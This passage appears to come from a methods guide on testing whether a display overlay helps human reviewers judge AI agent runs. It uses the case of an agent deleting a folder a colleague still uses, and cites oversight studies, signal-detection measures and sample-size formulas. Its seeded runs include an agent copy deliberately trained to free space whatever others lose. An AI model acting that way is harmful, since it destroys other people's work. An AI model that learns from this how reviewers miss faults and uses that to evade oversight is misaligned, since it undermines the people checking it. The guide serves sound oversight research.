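| Bad aim | Trains a copy of the agent to free space whatever others lose | The copy still deletes the folder after a plain warning |
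| Missing information | Removes every sign that the folder is in use from the listing | Deletions become rare once a plain warning is there |
| Information ignored | Leaves a lock file in the listing | Deletions are equally common without the lock file, but rare after a plain warning |
| No fault | Uses a folder that really is an old cache | No program has the folder open |

Using a secret instruction to create the bad aim would be easier, but the instruction would be part of the agent's input. A faithful display would therefore show reviewers the answer, while hiding the instruction would leave out the most important line of the input.

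Simulated tools make such runs safe to produce because they can return any listing the team wants without touching real files. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 570 expert-checked safety cases that use simulated tools, each with its own pass-or-fail criteria. In some cases a well-meaning user makes an ambiguous request, and in others a user tries to steer the agent into causing harm. An agent that falls for a trick doesn't necessarily have a bad aim, so the studio would still have to produce its own runs with agents that do.

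Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, made weaker versions of a trained game-playing agent by adding random noise to one layer of its network. A tournament established the true ranking of six agents. Seven of the ten participants placed the best agent correctly and seven placed the worst correctly, but only three got either of the middle two right. A test needs cases of intermediate difficulty, because people will get the easiest cases right and the hardest wrong whatever the display.

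Some runs should contain clues in the actions, about as often as real runs do. If the action logs were all identical, people who saw only the actions would have to guess, and people shown any display of the input would do better.

### Four comparison groups

The team assigns reviewers at random to four groups.

| Group | What reviewers see | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actions only | |
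| B | Actions and the raw input | With A: the value of the agent's observations |
| C | Actions, input and the real overlay | With B: the value of adding the overlay |
| D | Actions, input and a sham overlay | With C: the value of what the overlay marks |

A *sham overlay* looks like the real one but carries no information about the run. The team can make one by taking the pattern of marks from another run and placing the same number of highlights on similar-looking lines. In the pilot, the team should ask people whether the highlights made sense, because an obvious sham wouldn't reassure anyone.

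*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is a flawed test, because almost any explanation that isn't plainly false makes people more satisfied. The effect on trust is less consistent. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study in which uninformative explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had.

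*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a sham of this kind with forecasts of a household's electricity use. The judges, which were language models, were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the correct one and 45.8% with the sham, an explanation written for a different forecast. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence, although the rise with the sham narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The result is a reason to include a sham group, but it doesn't show how people would respond.

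Reviewers have to do better with the real overlay than with either the sham or the raw input. A sham can draw their attention to the wrong lines and make them do worse, in which case even a useless overlay would outperform it.

All four groups should receive the same briefing. In two online experiments on checking information that AI had extracted from documents or other material, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found that what people learned beforehand and the design of the display both affected how well they detected errors. The team should tell participants about the sham afterwards and never use a sham when approving real work.

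### The order of a review session

After-Action Review is a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for people assessing AI agents. A facilitator leads the reviewer through seven steps, repeating steps 3 to 6 for each decision. The studio could use the steps as follows.

| Step | In the studio's test |
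|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | Explain the display and the verdicts available |
| 2. Explain the agent's objective | Say that an employee asked the agent to free some space |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | Stop before the deletion and ask what the agent should do next |
| 4. Identify what happened | Show the deletion and ask for a description |
| 5. Examine why it happened | Ask what the agent could have known, then for a verdict and a level of confidence |
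| 6. Draw lessons from the decision | Reveal the outcome, and ask for a second verdict and what should change |
| 7. Draw lessons from the session | Ask which mistakes recurred |

In the fifth step, reviewers must record in writing, for each important fact, whether it reached the agent, what evidence there is that the agent used it, and whether the agent could easily have found it out. Someone in group A will often have to write "unknown". The software then locks the verdict before revealing the outcome, because a bad result can make the same decision look worse. Comparing the verdicts from before and after the reveal shows how much the outcome changed reviewers' judgments. The outcome doesn't reveal the right answer, since the colleague loses a night's work in all three kinds of faulty run.

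In Dodge and colleagues' procedure, people wrote down why they thought the agent had acted as it did, and only then saw its explanation. The studio could likewise hold back the overlay until reviewers have written their own account, and give the other groups the same pause. But if reviewers will normally see the overlay from the start, the test should show it from the start too.

### What studies of After-Action Review for AI found

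Dodge and colleagues tried the method on a strategy game, first with 11 people and then with 22. Many participants in the first study said it kept their thinking organised. Several also became sure of the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two moves ahead. In the second study, 10 of the 21 people with usable screen recordings only moved around the explanation and zoomed in or out. Reviewers who do the same will see only what the display includes by default. Neither study had a comparison group that worked without the method.

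*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled comparison with 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. Participants looked for ten errors in the agent's predictions, such as a base regaining health when the rules made that impossible. The errors were the agent's own, but the researchers exaggerated some that were hard to notice. All participants predicted the agent's next move and saw the same explanations, but only one group answered the after-action review's questions about why the agent had acted as it did and what should change.

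| Average result | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who used the review found about three times as large a share of the errors as those who didn't, but they still missed most of them. The paper describes them as almost six times as likely to find a given error, but that figure is an odds ratio.

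The review group also spent significantly more time, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one part of the explanation before starting another. Any of these might account for some of the improvement. All participants knew in advance that the agent would lose, and every explanation they saw contained errors. The study is therefore good evidence for a structured search, but it doesn't test whether the method protects people from hindsight bias or from finding fault with a sound run.

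*Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues) extends the method to long games by having people look over the whole game before they choose which decisions to examine. This helps in an investigation, but it shows people the outcome before they examine the decisions, so a team testing a display should choose the decisions itself.

### Suspicion and discrimination

Reporting a bad aim is a *hit* if the run has one and a *false alarm* if it doesn't. Hits alone are a poor measure, because a reviewer who reported a bad aim in every run would catch every real one. Signal detection theory addresses this by using separate measures for how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they report a problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people checking AI systems for inaccurate and unfair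 outputs.

If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, discrimination is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. Suppose each group judges 100 bad-aim runs and 100 others.

| | Raw input | With overlay | A more useful overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| False alarms | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Correct verdicts out of 200 | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 155 (77.5%) |
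| $d'$ | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.52 |

For the raw input, $z(0.60)$ is 0.25 and $z(0.20)$ is −0.84, a difference of about 1.10. With the first overlay, reviewers caught 15 more bad aims but also wrongly accused 15 more agents. They became more suspicious but no better at telling the cases apart. Reporting only the hits would make this overlay look like a success.

As with the automated judges, everyday use would bring more false alarms for each extra fault caught, because faults are rarer there. If 50 of 1,000 runs had a bad aim, the first overlay would add 19 false alarms for every extra bad aim caught. A team might accept that if a missed bad aim could be disastrous, but it could probably get the same result by telling reviewers to be more suspicious.

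The formula assumes that the evidence in both kinds of run follows bell curves of equal width. It gives no finite value when a rate is 0% or 100%, so analysts commonly adjust the counts slightly. The team should report hits and false alarms beside $d'$, and break down the false alarms by runs with missing information, ignored information and no fault. An overlay that made reviewers mistake ignored warnings for bad aims would need a different fix from one that made them suspicious of every run.

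### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose the team hopes to raise correct verdicts from $p_1 = 60\%$ to $p_2 = 75\%$. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large if it is real, with the usual 5% significance threshold. The number of independent judgements per group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4275}{0.0225} \approx 150.$$

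Four groups therefore need about 600 judgements. If the team makes three main comparisons and uses a stricter significance threshold to account for them, it needs about 200 judgements per group. The two 2026 studies that compared displays for checking web agents' answers collected 48 and 56 verdicts per display in their final comparisons.

Detecting a change in $d'$ can take more judgements. To distinguish 1.10 from 1.52 in the table above with the same power, the team would need roughly 670 per group, half of them on bad-aim runs.

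These figures assume that every judgement is independent, as if each came from a different person looking at a different run. In practice, one reviewer judges several runs, and a careful reviewer tends to do well on all of them. If each person judges $m$ runs and $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person, the team has to multiply the required number by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

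If each reviewer judges ten runs and the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer is 0.1, the number of judgements needed is multiplied by 1.9. Each group then needs 285 judgements, which takes 29 reviewers instead of 15.

A repeated-measures design, in which every reviewer uses both displays on different runs, can also reduce the number of reviewers needed, because differences in general skill largely cancel out. With the same correlation, about 27 people judging five runs with each display could replace two groups of 29. This assumes that the display helps everyone about equally and that people don't carry over what they learn from it. Someone who has used an overlay that marks lock files may start looking for them in the raw input, so separate groups are safer when a display teaches people what to look for.

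The runs repeat as well. If everyone judges the same ten runs, the result may hold only for those ten, and the programming tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues used varied greatly in difficulty. A mixed-effects model allows for both kinds of repetition:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{display}} + u_{\text{reviewer}} + v_{\text{run}}.$$

The last two terms account for differences in reviewer skill and run difficulty. The model can't make up for having very few runs, so the team should build several versions of each fault and rotate them among the displays.

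The order of the displays should vary too. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. If everyone used the new display second, a similar improvement could be mistaken for an effect of the display. The studio should reveal the true causes only at the end of the session.

### Confidence and time

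Reviewers should give the probability that each verdict is right, so that the team can compare confidence with accuracy. Suppose accuracy is about 70% in groups B, C and D, while average confidence is 73% with the raw input, 84% with the real overlay and 82% with the sham. The extra confidence is then unwarranted, because accuracy did not rise with it, and most of it comes from seeing any overlay, real or sham. The team should also compare reviewers' confidence in right verdicts with their confidence in wrong ones.

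Asking reviewers to rate their thoroughness separately could help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the 16 people who caught one silent fault and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough for the fault they caught, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. Confidence hardly fell even after people saw their results from the first round.

The team should measure time for every verdict, including the wrong ones. If reviewers take six minutes per run and get 70% right, they reach seven correct verdicts an hour. A display that raises accuracy to 77.5% but increases review time to eight minutes per run would lower that to 5.8. The slower display could still be better for reviewing a few dangerous actions. The team can repeat the comparison with a fixed time limit to find out whether the display or the extra time improved the verdicts.

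### Keeping, changing or dropping a display

The team should agree on its decision rules before it sees the results. The rules below are for an overlay. The team can judge the raw input the same way, by comparing groups A and B.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| $d'$ beats both the raw input and the sham by the agreed minimum, and confidence in wrong verdicts doesn't rise | Keep |
| $d'$ is practically the same as with the raw input, but reviewers are faster and no more overconfident | Keep as a way to save time |
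| Hits and false alarms rise together | Change the instructions or the number of marks, then retest |
| Reviewers improve on one kind of fault only | Limit the overlay to that job |
| Confidence in wrong verdicts rises | Change the design, even if accuracy also rises |
| $d'$ falls, or reviewers gain neither accuracy nor time | Drop the overlay and keep the raw input |
| The results fit both a useful gain and no gain | Collect more data before deciding |

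Finding no statistically significant difference between two displays doesn't show that they are equally good. Lukassen and colleagues set a range of effects too small to matter, about five percentage points either way from a 40% starting point. They would call two conditions equivalent only if at least 95% of the estimated probability fell inside that range. In one comparison only 34.8% did, so the study couldn't rule out a useful effect or a harmful one. The studio should set its own range based on how serious a wrong verdict would be.

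### When to repeat the test

A new model may use different parts of the same input, so an overlay that worked for the old model could mark the wrong lines. The team should first check the overlay by rerunning steps with altered input, then repeat the test with reviewers. It should also repeat the test when the input format changes, such as when the agent moves from accessibility trees to screenshots or the software begins to shorten old messages. The same applies when the agent takes on a new kind of task, a new group of reviewers uses the display, or the agent is trained on verdicts that reviewers reached with it.

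Each repeat of the test needs new runs, because reviewers soon learn to recognise old faults. Between full tests, the team can add a few seeded runs to ordinary work, as long as reviewers know this happens and the runs can't trigger real actions. With twenty seeded faults, a 60% hit rate would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. A check of that size could reveal a sharp drop in performance but would probably miss a gradual decline.
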